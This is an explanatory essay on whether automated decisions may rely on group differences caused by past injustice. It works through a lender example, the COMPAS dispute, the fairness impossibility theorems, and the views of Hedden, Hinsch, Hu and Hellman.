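# Group differences caused by past injustice and their use in automated decisions

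## How an accurate model reproduces an inherited disadvantage

Lenders, employers, courts and hospitals use statistical models to estimate, for example, whether an applicant will repay a loan or a defendant will commit another crime. The models use facts such as income, schooling or arrest record, some of which differ between racial groups, or between men and women, because of past injustice. If employers have long turned away Black applicants, Black households will tend to earn less, and a lender who looks at income will refuse them more often, even if the lender bears them no ill will and does not know anyone's race. An *inherited disadvantage* is a lack of wealth, skill, health or opportunity that traces back to an earlier injustice, whether to the person or to their family or group.

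Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists disagree about whether a decision-maker may act on a group's worse results on some measured outcome when past injustice caused them. The problem is older than computers, since bank managers faced it when they asked loan applicants for payslips. Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, argues that machine learning has extended the problem because more decisions now rely on data, and they use more of it.

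An *attribute* is a fact about a person that a model uses as input. The *target* is what the model's users want to predict, such as repayment of a loan. To build the model, developers take past cases and give each one a *label*, the recorded data that stand for the target, such as a missed payment on file. Training finds the formula that best links attributes to labels in those cases. When applied to a new person, the formula produces a *score*, often an estimated probability. People choose the *threshold*, the score at which a prediction becomes a decision. A *protected group* is a group of people who share a trait covered by discrimination law, such as race or sex.

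### A lender who sees only income

Suppose a lender has 1,000 loan applicants from each of two groups, A and B. In both groups, high earners repay 90% of the time and low earners 60%. Group A has 800 high earners and group B has 400. Assume that earlier job discrimination against B caused this entire gap. The lender's records contain no mistakes, and it knows only each applicant's income. It gives high earners a score of 90% and low earners 60%, and lends to anyone who scores above 80%.

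| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High earners (approved) | 800 | 400 |
| of whom repay | 720 | 360 |
| Low earners (refused) | 200 | 600 |
| of whom would have repaid | 120 | 360 |
| All who repay or would have repaid | 840 | 720 |
| All who default or would have defaulted | 160 | 280 |

The lender approves 80% of group A and 40% of group B. Past discrimination in hiring caused this gap in lending, although the lender took no part in that discrimination.

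The *base rate* of a group is the share of its members for whom the predicted outcome occurs. For repayment, the base rates are 84% in A and 72% in B. The lender's scores are also *calibrated*, meaning that people with the same score repay equally often, whatever their group. A score of 90% corresponds to a 90% repayment rate in both groups. Approved borrowers therefore repay equally often, 720 out of 800 in A and 360 out of 400 in B. A lender accused of bias would cite this equal repayment rate first.

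A refused applicant from B would compare how often the lender turns away people who would have repaid. The lender refuses 120 of the 840 such people in A (14%) and 360 of the 720 in B (50%). The opposite mistake also favours A, because the lender approves 50% of the people in A who would default but only 14% of those in B.

Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, explains why an accurate model must predict worse outcomes for a disadvantaged group. If it did not, either the model would be distorted or the group would not really be disadvantaged. The errors are lopsided for the same reason. Members of a disadvantaged group more often have the characteristics associated with a bad outcome, and this is true even of those who will never have that outcome, such as the 360 reliable low earners in B.

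Hiding group membership cannot help here, because the lender never knew it. Computer scientists call this approach "fairness through unawareness", and *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) repeats the usual objection that other attributes, such as address, carry the same information. Replacing income with another attribute may not help much either. In one of Hellman's examples, Darnell earns little because employers discriminated against him, and a lender uses his credit history, health and marital status instead of his salary. The same discrimination has probably damaged all of these. Hellman concludes that the search for better attributes may turn up more effects of the same cause, but not that lenders should give it up.

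More information would shrink the gap without closing it. A lender with perfect foresight would approve every reliable borrower and no one else, which would mean approving 84% of A and 72% of B. So 12 points of the 40-point gap in approvals come from the difference in repayment itself, and the other 28 arise because income is a crude predictor of repayment.

### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known controversy in the field arose in 2016 over a pattern like the lender's. It concerned COMPAS, a commercial tool made by Northpointe that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Many US states and localities use it to help decide bail, sentencing and parole. It does not use race as an input. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and compared them with court and jail records from the following two years.

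According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants had received a medium or high risk score. Among those who did reoffend, 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants had received a low score. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants.

Northpointe replied that a high score meant the same thing for both groups. ProPublica's own counts roughly support this, since 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants with medium or high scores went on to reoffend. In response, ProPublica granted that the tool classified Black and white defendants correctly at about the same rate, but said that things look very different to the people it wrongly marks as future criminals.

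The percentages that ProPublica stressed are *false positive rates*. The false positive rate is the share of people without the predicted outcome whom the model flags as likely to have it. In Broward County, 1,795 Black defendants did not reoffend and 805 of them had a medium or high score, which gives 45%. The denominator is easy to get wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Algorithmic Fairness* divides instead by everyone the tool flagged. With ProPublica's counts, that gives 37% for Black defendants and 41% for white defendants, which removes the basis for ProPublica's complaint. In the lender example, with default as the predicted outcome and refusal as the flag, the false positive rates are 14% in A and 50% in B. The *false negative rate* is the share of people with the outcome whom the model fails to flag, which in the same example is 50% in A and 14% in B.

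A re-analysis, *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), found that ProPublica had kept too many reoffenders when assembling its two-year sample. Correcting this error lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2% and changes the share of flagged defendants who reoffend. But it has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so the disparity at the centre of the dispute remains.

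### What the impossibility results prove

Both sides of the dispute had their figures broadly right, and two mathematical papers showed why. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, starts from an equation that holds for any yes-or-no prediction. Let *p* be the base rate of the predicted outcome in a group, FPR and FNR the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV the positive predictive value, meaning the share of flagged people who really have the outcome. Then

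$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times (1-\text{FNR})$$

The equation follows from the definitions of its terms. For the lender, 40% of refused applicants would have defaulted in either group, so PPV is 0.4 in both. The base rate of default is 0.16 in A and 0.28 in B. With A's false negative rate of one half, its false positive rate is 0.19 × 1.5 × 0.5, or 14%. For B, the false positive rate is 0.39 × 1.5 × 0.86, or 50%.

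If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates *p*, and their false positive rates are equal, they cannot also have equal false negative rates (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026). The same work simulates 20,000 people in two groups with base rates of 50% and 30% and a score calibrated by construction, and the gap in error rates does not close at any threshold. In the Broward data, Chouldechova found reoffending rates of 51% among Black defendants and 39% among white defendants, so the factor *p*/(1−*p*) is about 1.04 for Black defendants and 0.64 for white defendants. With PPV and the false negative rate held equal, that difference alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants.

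*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related theorem about scores before any threshold is applied. The scores must be calibrated within each group and balanced in two ways: the average score among people who have the outcome must be the same in both groups, and so must the average among people who do not have it. All three conditions can hold together only if the attributes allow perfect prediction or the groups have equal base rates.

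The lender's numbers are enough to follow the proof. Calibration forces the scores in a group to add up to the number of people who repay. In A, 800 scores of 0.9 and 200 scores of 0.6 add up to 840. Let *x* be the average score of people who default and *y* the average score of people who repay, and suppose that both averages are the same in the two groups. Then

- for A, 160*x* + 840*y* = 840
- for B, 280*x* + 720*y* = 720

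These two lines differ and cross only at *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, where prediction is perfect because every defaulter scores zero and every repayer scores one. If the base rates were equal, the lines would coincide and the conflict would disappear. The lender has neither perfect prediction nor equal base rates, so people who repay score 86% on average in A and 75% in B. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that relaxing the three conditions slightly helps little, since meeting all of them even approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. Their theorem applies however the scores are produced, so a loan officer who assigned them by hand would face the same limits.

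The lender can equalize error rates by using a lottery to refuse about 26% of A's high earners and approve about 26% of B's low earners. Both error rates are then 37% in both groups. But the lender has refused 210 good prospects from A and approved 158 weaker ones from B, approved borrowers now repay 90% of the time in A and 82% in B, and the lender has to know who belongs to which group. Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, study when calibrated scores can lead to decisions with equal error rates. Such cases do not contradict Chouldechova, because calibrated scores do not guarantee that approval or refusal implies the same chance of repayment in each group.

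Conflicts of this kind were known long before COMPAS. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) traces them to research on educational and employment tests in the 1960s and 1970s. It also proves, more generally, that whenever two groups' data differ, a model can meet every fairness criterion on a finite list and still fail one that is not on the list.

The theorems assume that base rates are fixed, which matters for inherited disadvantage. Penn and Patty (2026) drop this assumption in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*. In their model, people choose how to behave in light of how the system will classify them. An institution first equalises error rates and then adjusts the stakes, such as the size of a fine or the level of a benefit, until both groups behave alike. This makes base rates equal and removes the conflict between equal error rates and equal predictive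 value. However, the same decision may then carry different consequences for members of different groups. A lender, for example, might approve applicants from both groups but give them different loan terms.

None of these results depends on why the base rates differ. If group B earned less because its members preferred low-paid work, every number in the lender example would stay the same. The mathematics shows which measures must diverge, but not whether the history behind the base rates gives anyone a reason to decide differently.

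### Inaccurate data and accurate data about an unjust world

Hellman distinguishes two complaints that people may have when they call a model's data "biased." First, injustice can make data inaccurate. If sexist managers write worse reviews for women who perform as well as men, a model trained on those reviews will underrate women. Arrest records have a similar defect, since they reflect policing as well as crime. Second, injustice can worsen the facts themselves. Discrimination lowers wages, and poorly funded schools leave children with fewer skills, but a file that lists those wages and skills is still accurate. Eidelson likewise distinguishes forces that bias the data from forces that bias the facts.

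Better measurement corrects inaccurate data and so makes the model more accurate. Hellman expects such errors to become rarer as data collection improves. But better measurement does not help the lender, whose records were accurate from the start. A lender who disregards B's low incomes gives up useful information, which an employer who corrects the sexist reviews does not.

A calibration check can sometimes show whether a disparity comes from distorted data or from facts that injustice has distorted. Suppose the lender's files wrongly listed 100 of B's 400 high earners as low earners. The "low earners" of B would then repay 64% of the time, against 60% in A, and that difference would reveal the error. The check works only if the label is accurate. When the biased record is itself the label, as with the managers' reviews, a model can be perfectly calibrated against it and still be wrong about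 the people. The same doubt applies to COMPAS, because ProPublica, following Northpointe's own guide, counted a new arrest as reoffending. Some of the gap in base rates may therefore be an artefact of policing. Eidelson thinks that distorted data and distorted facts each account for a significant part of the disparities that predictive models produce, and that this is almost unavoidable in an unjust society.

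### Using group membership and using what injustice has shaped

Judging applicants by income is different from judging them by group, though the two are easily confused. A lender who cannot observe income might know only that A repays 84% of the time and B 72%. With the threshold still at 80%, this lender approves everyone in A and no one in B. The 400 high earners in B, who would repay 90% of the time, are denied loans, while 200 low earners in A receive them. Economists use the term *statistical discrimination* for treating a person according to a group's average because that average is informative.

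Hellman distinguishes the direct case, in which sex is used to predict creditworthiness, from the indirect case, in which income is used and injustice has made income differ by sex. She holds that both can wrong people, but US law treats them very differently. As she described it in 2020, the law forbids most classification by race or sex, even where it would predict well. A neutral rule that excludes one group more than another has a *disparate impact*, which lawyers outside the US call *indirect discrimination*. Such a rule does not violate the US Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. Statutes restrict such rules in certain areas, but an employer can defend one by showing business necessity.

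Some attributes fall between the two cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a hiring model that marks down graduates of certain women's colleges. If attendance there predicts poor performance only because it correlates with being a woman, then the college is a *proxy*, a measured fact used in place of another, and the model comes close to using sex itself. Income in the lender example, by contrast, separates good risks from bad ones within each group, so its predictive value does not depend on its link with group membership.

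Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, whose argument the encyclopedia reports, hold that being steered towards mathematics is part of what being male means socially, so a model that rewards a mathematics degree still takes sex into account. Someone who accepts the same about income and race will see less difference between the two lenders, but they still treat individuals differently. The lender who looks only at the group refuses a high earner from B and approves a low earner from A. The lender who looks at income treats high earners from both groups alike, and judges reliable low earners in both by the same average. The complaint that a person has suffered for the average of their race or sex therefore applies to the first lender. To criticise the second, one has to appeal to how the incomes came to differ or to the effects of the refusals.

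## The view that an accurate prediction may be used whatever its cause

According to one influential view, the lender's scores need only be accurate for both groups. If low earners default more often, the lender may act on that fact, whether their low earnings result from discrimination, bad luck or choice. Defenders of this view accept that the discrimination is wrong, but they think someone else, usually the government, should remedy it. Economists, insurers and philosophers have defended forms of the view. They disagree about which statistical test an acceptable prediction must pass.

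### Statistical discrimination and the fair price of a risk

Economists first explained unequal treatment by taste: some employers dislike a group and will pay to avoid it. In the early 1970s Edmund Phelps and Kenneth Arrow showed that unequal treatment can arise without any dislike. Fang and Moro (2010), in *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action*, set out a version of Phelps's model. An employer cannot observe a worker's skill *q*, but does observe the worker's group and a test score *θ*, which equals *q* plus a random error. Skill in the group has mean *μ* and variance *σ*², and the error has variance *σ*<sub>ε</sub>². If skill and error follow normal distributions, the employer's best estimate of skill is

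$$E(q\mid\theta) = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2}\,\theta + \frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{\sigma^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2}\,\mu$$

The employer's estimate of a worker's skill is a weighted average of the worker's own score and the group's mean, and the group's mean counts for more when the test is noisier. Suppose the two weights are equal, and the mean is 100 in group A and 90 in group B. If one worker from each group scores 110, the employer estimates the skill of the worker from A at 105 and that of the worker from B at 100, and in a competitive market pays them accordingly.

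The employer is right on average, since workers from B who score 110 have an average skill of 100. Some economists therefore do not call the pay gap "economic discrimination", a term they reserve for paying different wages to workers with the same expected productivity. The model takes the ten-point gap between the groups as given, so the estimate would be the same whether the gap came from bad schools or from a cause that involved no injustice.

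In a second case, Phelps supposed that the groups are equally skilled but the test is noisier for B. High scorers from B then earn less than high scorers from A, low scorers from B earn more than low scorers from A, and average pay is equal. This equality disappears when jobs are scarce. Fang and Moro describe a 1996 result by Cornell and Welch in which the chance that every place goes to the group with the more informative signals approaches one as candidates come to outnumber places. An employer who cares only about accuracy can therefore shut out a group that is just as able. Arrow's model raises a different difficulty, because in it employers' beliefs help cause the group difference that makes those beliefs accurate.

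Insurers have a moral argument as well as an economic one. A premium is *actuarially fair* if it equals the expected cost of the insured person's claims. A driver with a 10% yearly chance of a $5,000 claim should pay $500, leaving overheads aside, and a driver with a 4% chance should pay $200. If both pay $350, the safer driver subsidises the riskier one and has a reason to leave, which pushes up the price for those who stay. *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination* (Hinsch, 2026) notes that higher premiums for young drivers do not count as unjustified age discrimination, because they reflect a difference in claims. Women cause fewer accidents on average, so they pay more when insurers have to ignore sex.

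For the lender, the argument favours charging low earners more interest over refusing them loans. If defaulters repay nothing, a lender must charge 11% interest to break even on people who repay 90% of the time, and 67% on people who repay 60% of the time. Both rates match the risk, but the higher rate also makes the people who suffered past discrimination pay for its effects, which actuarial fairness does not take into account.

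### Hedden's coins

The best-known philosophical argument on this side is by Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*. The impossibility results look like a moral dilemma only if fairness requires each of the conflicting criteria. Hedden considers eleven criteria and concludes that fairness requires at most one of them, calibration within groups. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, had already argued against treating equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness.

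Hedden asks whether a prediction is unfair to individuals because of their group membership, and treats the decisions people base on it as a separate matter. Hedden tests a proposed criterion of fairness by checking whether a plainly fair algorithm could violate it. If one could, the criterion is not necessary for fairness. Because the fairness of any real algorithm would be disputed, Hedden imagines one that predicts coin flips.

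Each person receives a random coin, labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and is then randomly assigned to room A or room B. The algorithm uses the number on the label as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above one half. It ignores the room, which has no influence on the coins, and no other method could be expected to predict as well.

Now suppose that room A has twelve people with coins labelled 0.75 and eight with coins labelled 0.125, while room B has ten labelled 0.6 and ten labelled 0.4. Let the coins land exactly as often as their labels imply. Ten of the twenty people in each room then get heads, so the base rates are equal. The rooms still differ on every criterion except calibration:

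| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who get tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Predictions of heads that come true | 75% | 60% |
| Predictions of tails that come true | 87.5% | 60% |
| False positive rate divided by false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
| All predictions that are wrong | 20% | 40% |
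| People predicted to get heads | 60% | 50% |
| Predicted heads divided by actual heads | 1.2 | 1.0 |

The gaps arise because the coins in room A are mostly easy to call, while those in room B are close to even. Nobody in room B has been treated unfairly because of the room, and Hedden holds that this would still be true if people won or lost money on the predictions. The example does not count against calibration, because every coin with a score of *x* has chance *x* of heads. Hedden also defends calibration directly, arguing that using a score that implied different chances in different groups would seem to mean treating people differently because of their group.

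Hedden then replaces the coins with real attributes, which people may have acquired through an unfair process, and again assigns people to the rooms at random. The algorithm can still violate the other ten criteria without being unfair to anyone because of their room.

This step helps the lender less than it seems to. People in the coin case are assigned to rooms at random, so their room has no link to the injustice, whereas employers turned away members of group B because they belonged to B. Hedden grants that race influences people's attributes in a way that rooms do not, but replies that a single counterexample is enough to show that a criterion is not necessary, which is logically correct. But Hedden also suggests that a person suffers unfairness in virtue of a trait when the trait causes or explains the treatment, and notes that this could cover a case where group membership causes some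 other attribute, which then causes the treatment. Low income in group B fits that description. The coin case does not settle whether the lender is unfair in this wider sense, because the room a person was in did not cause them to have a particular coin.

A paper summarized by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute argues that Hedden's reasoning does not apply to most automated decision systems now in use, and that some of the criteria Hedden rejects may be necessary for those systems. The paper accepts that the criteria are not necessary for every system.

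Calibration is also a weak guarantee, and Hedden does not claim that it is sufficient. Suppose the lender still scores A by income but gives everyone in B the group's average score of 72%. The scores are still calibrated, since 72% of B do repay. But with the threshold at 80%, the lender now refuses everyone in B, including 400 high earners who are as likely to repay as those it approves in A. Sharad Goel wrote more generally, in a talk abstract titled *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, that calibration is usually desirable but gives little assurance that decisions are equitable.

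### Equal predictive value as the test of a procedure

Hinsch's version can rule out that lender's practice. Hinsch separates the fairness of a procedure from the justice of its results. To be fair, a procedure must have a legitimate purpose and treat people equally. For a predictive model, Hinsch takes equal treatment to require equal *predictive values*, which means that positive predictions must come true equally often in every group, and so must negative predictions. The original lender meets this requirement, with 40% of its refusals correct in both groups. The lender who ignores income in B does not, because only 28% of the people it refuses there would have defaulted.

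To be relevant on this account, an attribute must predict the outcome but need not cause it. Hinsch would in principle allow even sex as one predictor among many, if it is informative and the predictive values stay equal.

Hinsch rejects equal error rates as a test of fairness for three main reasons. First, the false positive rate describes people who are known not to have the outcome, and a lender who knew who they were would not need a model. Second, a sound estimate of someone's risk of being misjudged should use all the available evidence, including that the model has flagged them. Third, error rates can be equal by accident, when unequal base rates and unequal predictive values offset each other, so one has to check the predictive values anyway. Hinsch also worries about "fairness shopping", in which companies pick the cheaper test if regulators accept either equal error rates or equal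 predictive values.

The first two reasons depend on taking the decision-maker's point of view. Hinsch considers an airline passenger who knows that he carries no bomb. The passenger can work out his risk of a false alarm from the false positive rate, but the security staff cannot, because they do not know that he is harmless. Hinsch replies that institutions cannot always be bound by what only the individual knows. He seems right about what the staff should believe, but reliable applicants in group B still have a complaint, because the lender refuses them far more often than equally reliable applicants in group A. Hinsch accepts that such gaps raise a question of justice, but denies that they make the procedure unfair.

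The question falls instead under two further demands, either of which a lender could fail even if it passed the procedural test. First, the burdens that a procedure puts on individuals, including the worst off, must be proportionate. A low credit rating for frequent moves may harm someone with little income or education far more than a well-paid professional. Second, the burdens must fit a just distribution across society. Here Hinsch suggests a principle of proportional representation, since senior managers and political leaders make decisions that affect everyone.

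Hedden and Hinsch cannot both be right about the procedure. In the coin case, predictions of heads come true 75% of the time in room A and 60% in room B, so the algorithm fails Hinsch's test, though it seems beyond reproach. Hinsch tolerates small differences, but this one is large. Hinsch also holds that predictive values can be used to tell whether a model follows the base rates fairly or introduces bias, but the rooms have equal base rates and the algorithm introduces no bias. A condition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Lazar and Stone handles both the coin case and the lender case better. They call a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and could be improved without making the predictions for others unreasonably worse. The coin algorithm is not unfair by this condition, because nobody can improve on its labels. The lender's model is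 unfair, because the lender ignores income in B and could start using it.

### An accurate predictor with an adjusted threshold

A refined form of the view also takes equity into account. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) write in *Algorithmic Fairness* that "a preference for fairness should not change the choice of estimator." They argue that an institution should build the most accurate predictor it can, using race if that improves accuracy, and then pursue equity by setting different thresholds for different groups.

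Suppose the lender has money for 1,200 loans and wants to give 600 to each group. If it ranks each group by income, it lends to 600 high earners in A, and to all 400 high earners and 200 low earners in B. Of these borrowers, 1,020 repay. If it instead ignores income because income reflects past discrimination, it has to draw lots within each group, and 936 repay. Both methods split the loans equally between the groups, so ignoring income only adds 84 defaults. If the lender were not concerned with equality, it would lend to the 1,200 high earners, and 1,080 would repay.

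Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness*, describe more general results of this kind. Computer scientists usually look for the most accurate model that satisfies a fairness constraint. Rambachan and colleagues instead start from a social planner who values both good outcomes and equality between groups. They find that the planner's preference for equality changes who is selected but does not change the prediction function.

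The case for including race or sex in a model is that the same attribute may predict differently in different groups. In *Discrimination In The Age Of Algorithms*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) imagine managers who rate men honestly and give every woman the lowest mark. A model trained without data on sex must use the ratings in the same way for everyone, and so underrates women. A model trained with that information and enough data would use the ratings only for men.

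Their evidence on race comes from a simulation of college admissions. They used a US survey that followed a national sample of students from the eighth grade in 1988 until 2000, and kept the 4,274 white and 469 Black students who had attended a four-year college. Three models used high school records, including standardised tests, to predict whether a student's college grade average would fall below 2.75. The first ignored race. The second also ignored race, but used high school data adjusted so that Black and white students had the same averages. The third used race. The researchers ranked Black and white students separately under each model and varied how many the college would admit from each list.

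They then compared classes in which 14% of the admitted students had grades below 2.75. Black students were about 10% of the sample. They made up 7% of the class under the race-blind model, 11% under the adjusted model and 19% under the race-aware model. The race-blind model did worse because high school results predicted college grades differently for Black and white students. It placed some Black students in the ninth of ten risk bands, while the race-aware model correctly placed them in the lowest.

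These large differences count against the assumption that removing race protects Black applicants. The evidence is limited, however, because everyone in the sample had already got into a college, the grades came from many different colleges, and 469 students is a small sample for learning a separate pattern. The direction of the effect also depends on the data. In Phelps's first case, knowing a worker's group lowers the estimate for members of B. Following the advice to use race would then reduce B's scores, and the threshold would have to drop to make up the loss.

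On this view, the cause of a group difference can matter, but only as evidence about the outcome being predicted, such as future grades. Kleinberg and colleagues compare two applicants who both scored 1,100 on the SAT, one from a rich suburb with excellent schools and the other from a poor and violent part of Chicago. The second had to overcome much more to earn that score. If this history makes the same score a sign of greater promise, an accurate model should predict higher grades for the second applicant. The model would instead predict lower grades if the second applicant's schooling had permanently lowered their prospects.

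Accuracy is also harder to establish than this view implies, because institutions usually observe outcomes only for the people they select. A lender does not learn whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Past discrimination can therefore make a group look better or worse in the data than it is. Rambachan and colleagues note that if judges release only the safest Black defendants, a model trained on released defendants will predict that Black defendants are relatively safe. *Discrimination In The Age Of Algorithms* describes the opposite case, in which a manager who feels threatened by able women hires only women who interviewed badly, and a model trained on the firm's staff then underrates women in general.

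### Whether calibration is worth demanding

Hu (2024) argues in *Does calibration mean what they say it means* that calibration does not ensure, as it is supposed to, that a score means the same thing whoever receives it. Everyone belongs to many groups, and calibration within one of them does not imply calibration within the others. Suppose that half of the 600 low earners in group B own their homes and repay 70% of the time, while the other half rent and repay 50% of the time, and that the low earners in A are split the same way. The lender's score of 60% is then calibrated by race, but it is too low for owners and too high for renters. For a renter from B, the score means a 60% chance of repayment when she is considered as a member of B, but a 50% chance when she is considered as a renter.

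Philosophers of probability call this the *reference class problem*. A single case falls into many classes, each with a different probability, and something has to determine which one applies. Hu argues that defenders of calibration assume an answer without arguing for it. Calibrating within every group does not solve the problem, because only a perfect predictor can do it. For any model that makes mistakes, one can define the group of people it is mistaken about, and its scores will not be calibrated for that group. Actuarial fairness has the same weakness, since a driver's expected claims depend on which class the insurer puts the driver in.

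One reply is that scores mean the same "on average". Hu answers that this still presupposes that race is the right class to average over. A more promising reply drops the claim about meaning and holds only that nobody should get a misleading score because of their race, whatever other errors the model makes. Defenders then have to explain why calibration matters for race and not for renting. The obvious explanation is that people have long suffered injustice because of race, but this makes past injustice relevant to which groups to check, if not to the scores themselves. Hu's objection doesn't help the case for equal error rates, because Hu extends it to other group statistics that are meant to secure fairness to individuals.

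Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness* objects that people do not think a lack of calibration makes a decision unfair in familiar settings such as hiring, and that it is hard to see why algorithms should face a different standard. Few people ask, for example, whether the men and women whom a manager rates as "strong" go on to do equally well. The argument covers only miscalibration that results from unequal base rates.

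A defender can answer that nobody asks because employers rarely keep the records. People do care about such figures when they exist. Researchers who study police searches, for example, compare how often officers find something on Black and white drivers, and treat a lower success rate for one group as a sign of bias. The ordinary view of hiring may be what needs revising. Still, the objection shows that the case for calibration cannot rest on common intuition alone.

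In some cases, people also think it fair to ignore accurate information. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports Eva's proposal that each group's average score should follow its base rate, because treating two groups as equally risky is unfair when one is riskier. Its counterexample is airport security, where everyone's bag is scanned although passengers differ in risk, and many see this as the fair arrangement. The example counts against a duty to act on every accurate difference, but it does not show that acting on one is wrong, which critics of the lender need to show.

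### Causes as a matter for social policy

These authors all think past injustice matters to what society should do, but not to the score. Rambachan and colleagues split the gap between two groups' predictions into differences in base rates, in how well the data measure the outcome, and in the model's estimation errors. Better data and modelling can reduce only the last two, while the difference in base rates may call for policy "further upstream".

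Hedden lists possible remedies, including reparations, criminal justice reform and changes to the tax code, and compares the problem to road pricing. A rush-hour charge reduces traffic but is a heavier burden on the poor. A city need not drop the charge or exempt poor drivers if it can cut their taxes. Similarly, a society can keep using the accurate score and repair the injustice through other policies.

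This division of labour works only if somebody does the repair. Hedden admits that the most effective measures may be politically impossible, and that the companies that build predictive models often have no power over how others use them. Hedden says that in some such cases there is good reason to modify or drop an algorithm that is itself fair. Rambachan and colleagues note that firms do not share the aims of an equity-minded planner, and that some may want to discriminate. Hinsch relies on a fair political process to set the limit on individual burdens, which gives little help to applicants in countries without such a process.

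Adjusted thresholds would let the deciding institution help address these group differences, but only by treating applicants differently by race. In 2019 Kleinberg and colleagues expected American courts to be very uncomfortable with explicit use of race. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina, so American colleges can no longer lawfully use the method that did best in the simulation.

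A refused applicant from group B may therefore hear that the lender has done nothing wrong and that the government owes them a remedy, while the government provides none. Defenders can reply that when one party fails in its duty, the duty does not automatically pass to another. But where the law allows it, the lender can help by applying a lower threshold, which is consistent with the case for accuracy. Hedden leaves open whether a lender must do so, and suggests only that public bodies may have stricter duties here than private ones.

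## The view that it is wrong to hold the effects of an injustice against its victim

Hellman argues that a lender has a moral reason not to hold a low income against someone whom discrimination has made poor, whatever the government does. She distinguishes this from two more familiar duties, to work for fairer institutions and to compensate victims of injustice. A lender that has done its share of both must still decide how to treat the victims of injustice who apply to it for loans.

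According to Hellman's *anti-compounding injustice principle*, the fact that an action will compound an earlier injustice is a moral reason against it, though stronger reasons can outweigh this one. She had earlier argued for a general duty of this kind in a 2018 chapter, *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice*. The chapter draws on an older idea that anyone who adopts a system carrying past discrimination into the present is still discriminating, except to the extent that safety and efficiency require the system.

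### The two conditions

An action compounds an injustice, in Hellman's sense, if it makes the harm of the injustice worse and the person acting takes the injustice or its immediate effects as a reason for acting. The word "compound" fits both conditions, since the verb can mean to make something bad worse and the noun means a mixture. The resulting harm is a mixture of what the original wrongdoer did and what the later actor does, so the later actor bears some responsibility for it.

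Hellman's first case is Amy, an abused woman who wants to buy life insurance. Abused women are more likely than others to die in the coming year. Leaving the abuser does not lower the risk, because women who leave are especially likely to be killed. An insurer that prices policies by expected claims will therefore charge Amy more. The abuse has already hurt her physically and emotionally, and now it also costs her money. The insurer also meets the second condition, because the abuse is its reason for the higher price.

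Without the second condition, anyone who set back a victim of injustice for any reason would share in the injustice. Eidelson reports an example from Hellman's 2018 chapter. An entrepreneur opens a business down the street from a competitor who is struggling after a robbery. The new business worsens the harm of the robbery, but the entrepreneur compounds the injustice only if they take the robbery, or the competitor's resulting difficulties, as a reason to open now.

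The principle would seldom apply if the injustice itself had to be the reason for the decision, as it is for Amy's insurer. Hellman extends it to the effects of injustice because of cases like Aliyah's. Aliyah went to a substandard school because of an unjust distribution of resources, and she left without the skills that many employers want. An employer turns her down for lacking those skills and does not care why she lacks them. Hellman concludes that this does not excuse the employer. The employer is less responsible than the state, but it chooses its hiring criteria and their weights, and it cannot ignore that injustice has left some applicants with poor skills.

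The principle covers both injustices, though they differ in kind. Assaulting Amy would be wrong regardless of how anyone else was treated, while Aliyah's complaint is largely that other children got more than she did without good reason.

Darnell's lender, which looks at his credit history, health and marital status instead of his salary, also acts on effects of injustice. Low pay, or an earlier predatory loan, may have damaged his credit history. The stress of discrimination harms health, and men with low salaries are less likely to marry.

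Hellman calls all of these direct effects, but marital status is at least two steps from the original wrong, since discrimination lowers pay and low pay lowers the chance of marriage. She sets no limit on the length of such a chain. Without a limit, almost every fact about a person from a disadvantaged group could count as an effect of injustice, and the second condition would exclude very little.

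### Direct and indirect use of a proxy

In Hellman's direct case, a lender uses sex to predict repayment, and injustice explains why sex is predictive. In her indirect case, the lender uses income, and injustice explains why income correlates with a protected trait.

If the injustice ended, the attribute would stop being useful for prediction in the direct case but not in the indirect one. If men and women earned the same, sex would no longer help this lender predict defaults. Low income still would, because low earners would presumably default more often in a just society too.

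The direct case also doesn't fit the definition well. The correlation between sex and repayment is an effect of injustice, but sex itself is not. A lender who refuses a well-paid woman because women earn less on average may not be worsening any injustice she herself has suffered. Hellman could reply that the injustice was done to women as a group, but she usually describes compounding as happening to an individual victim.

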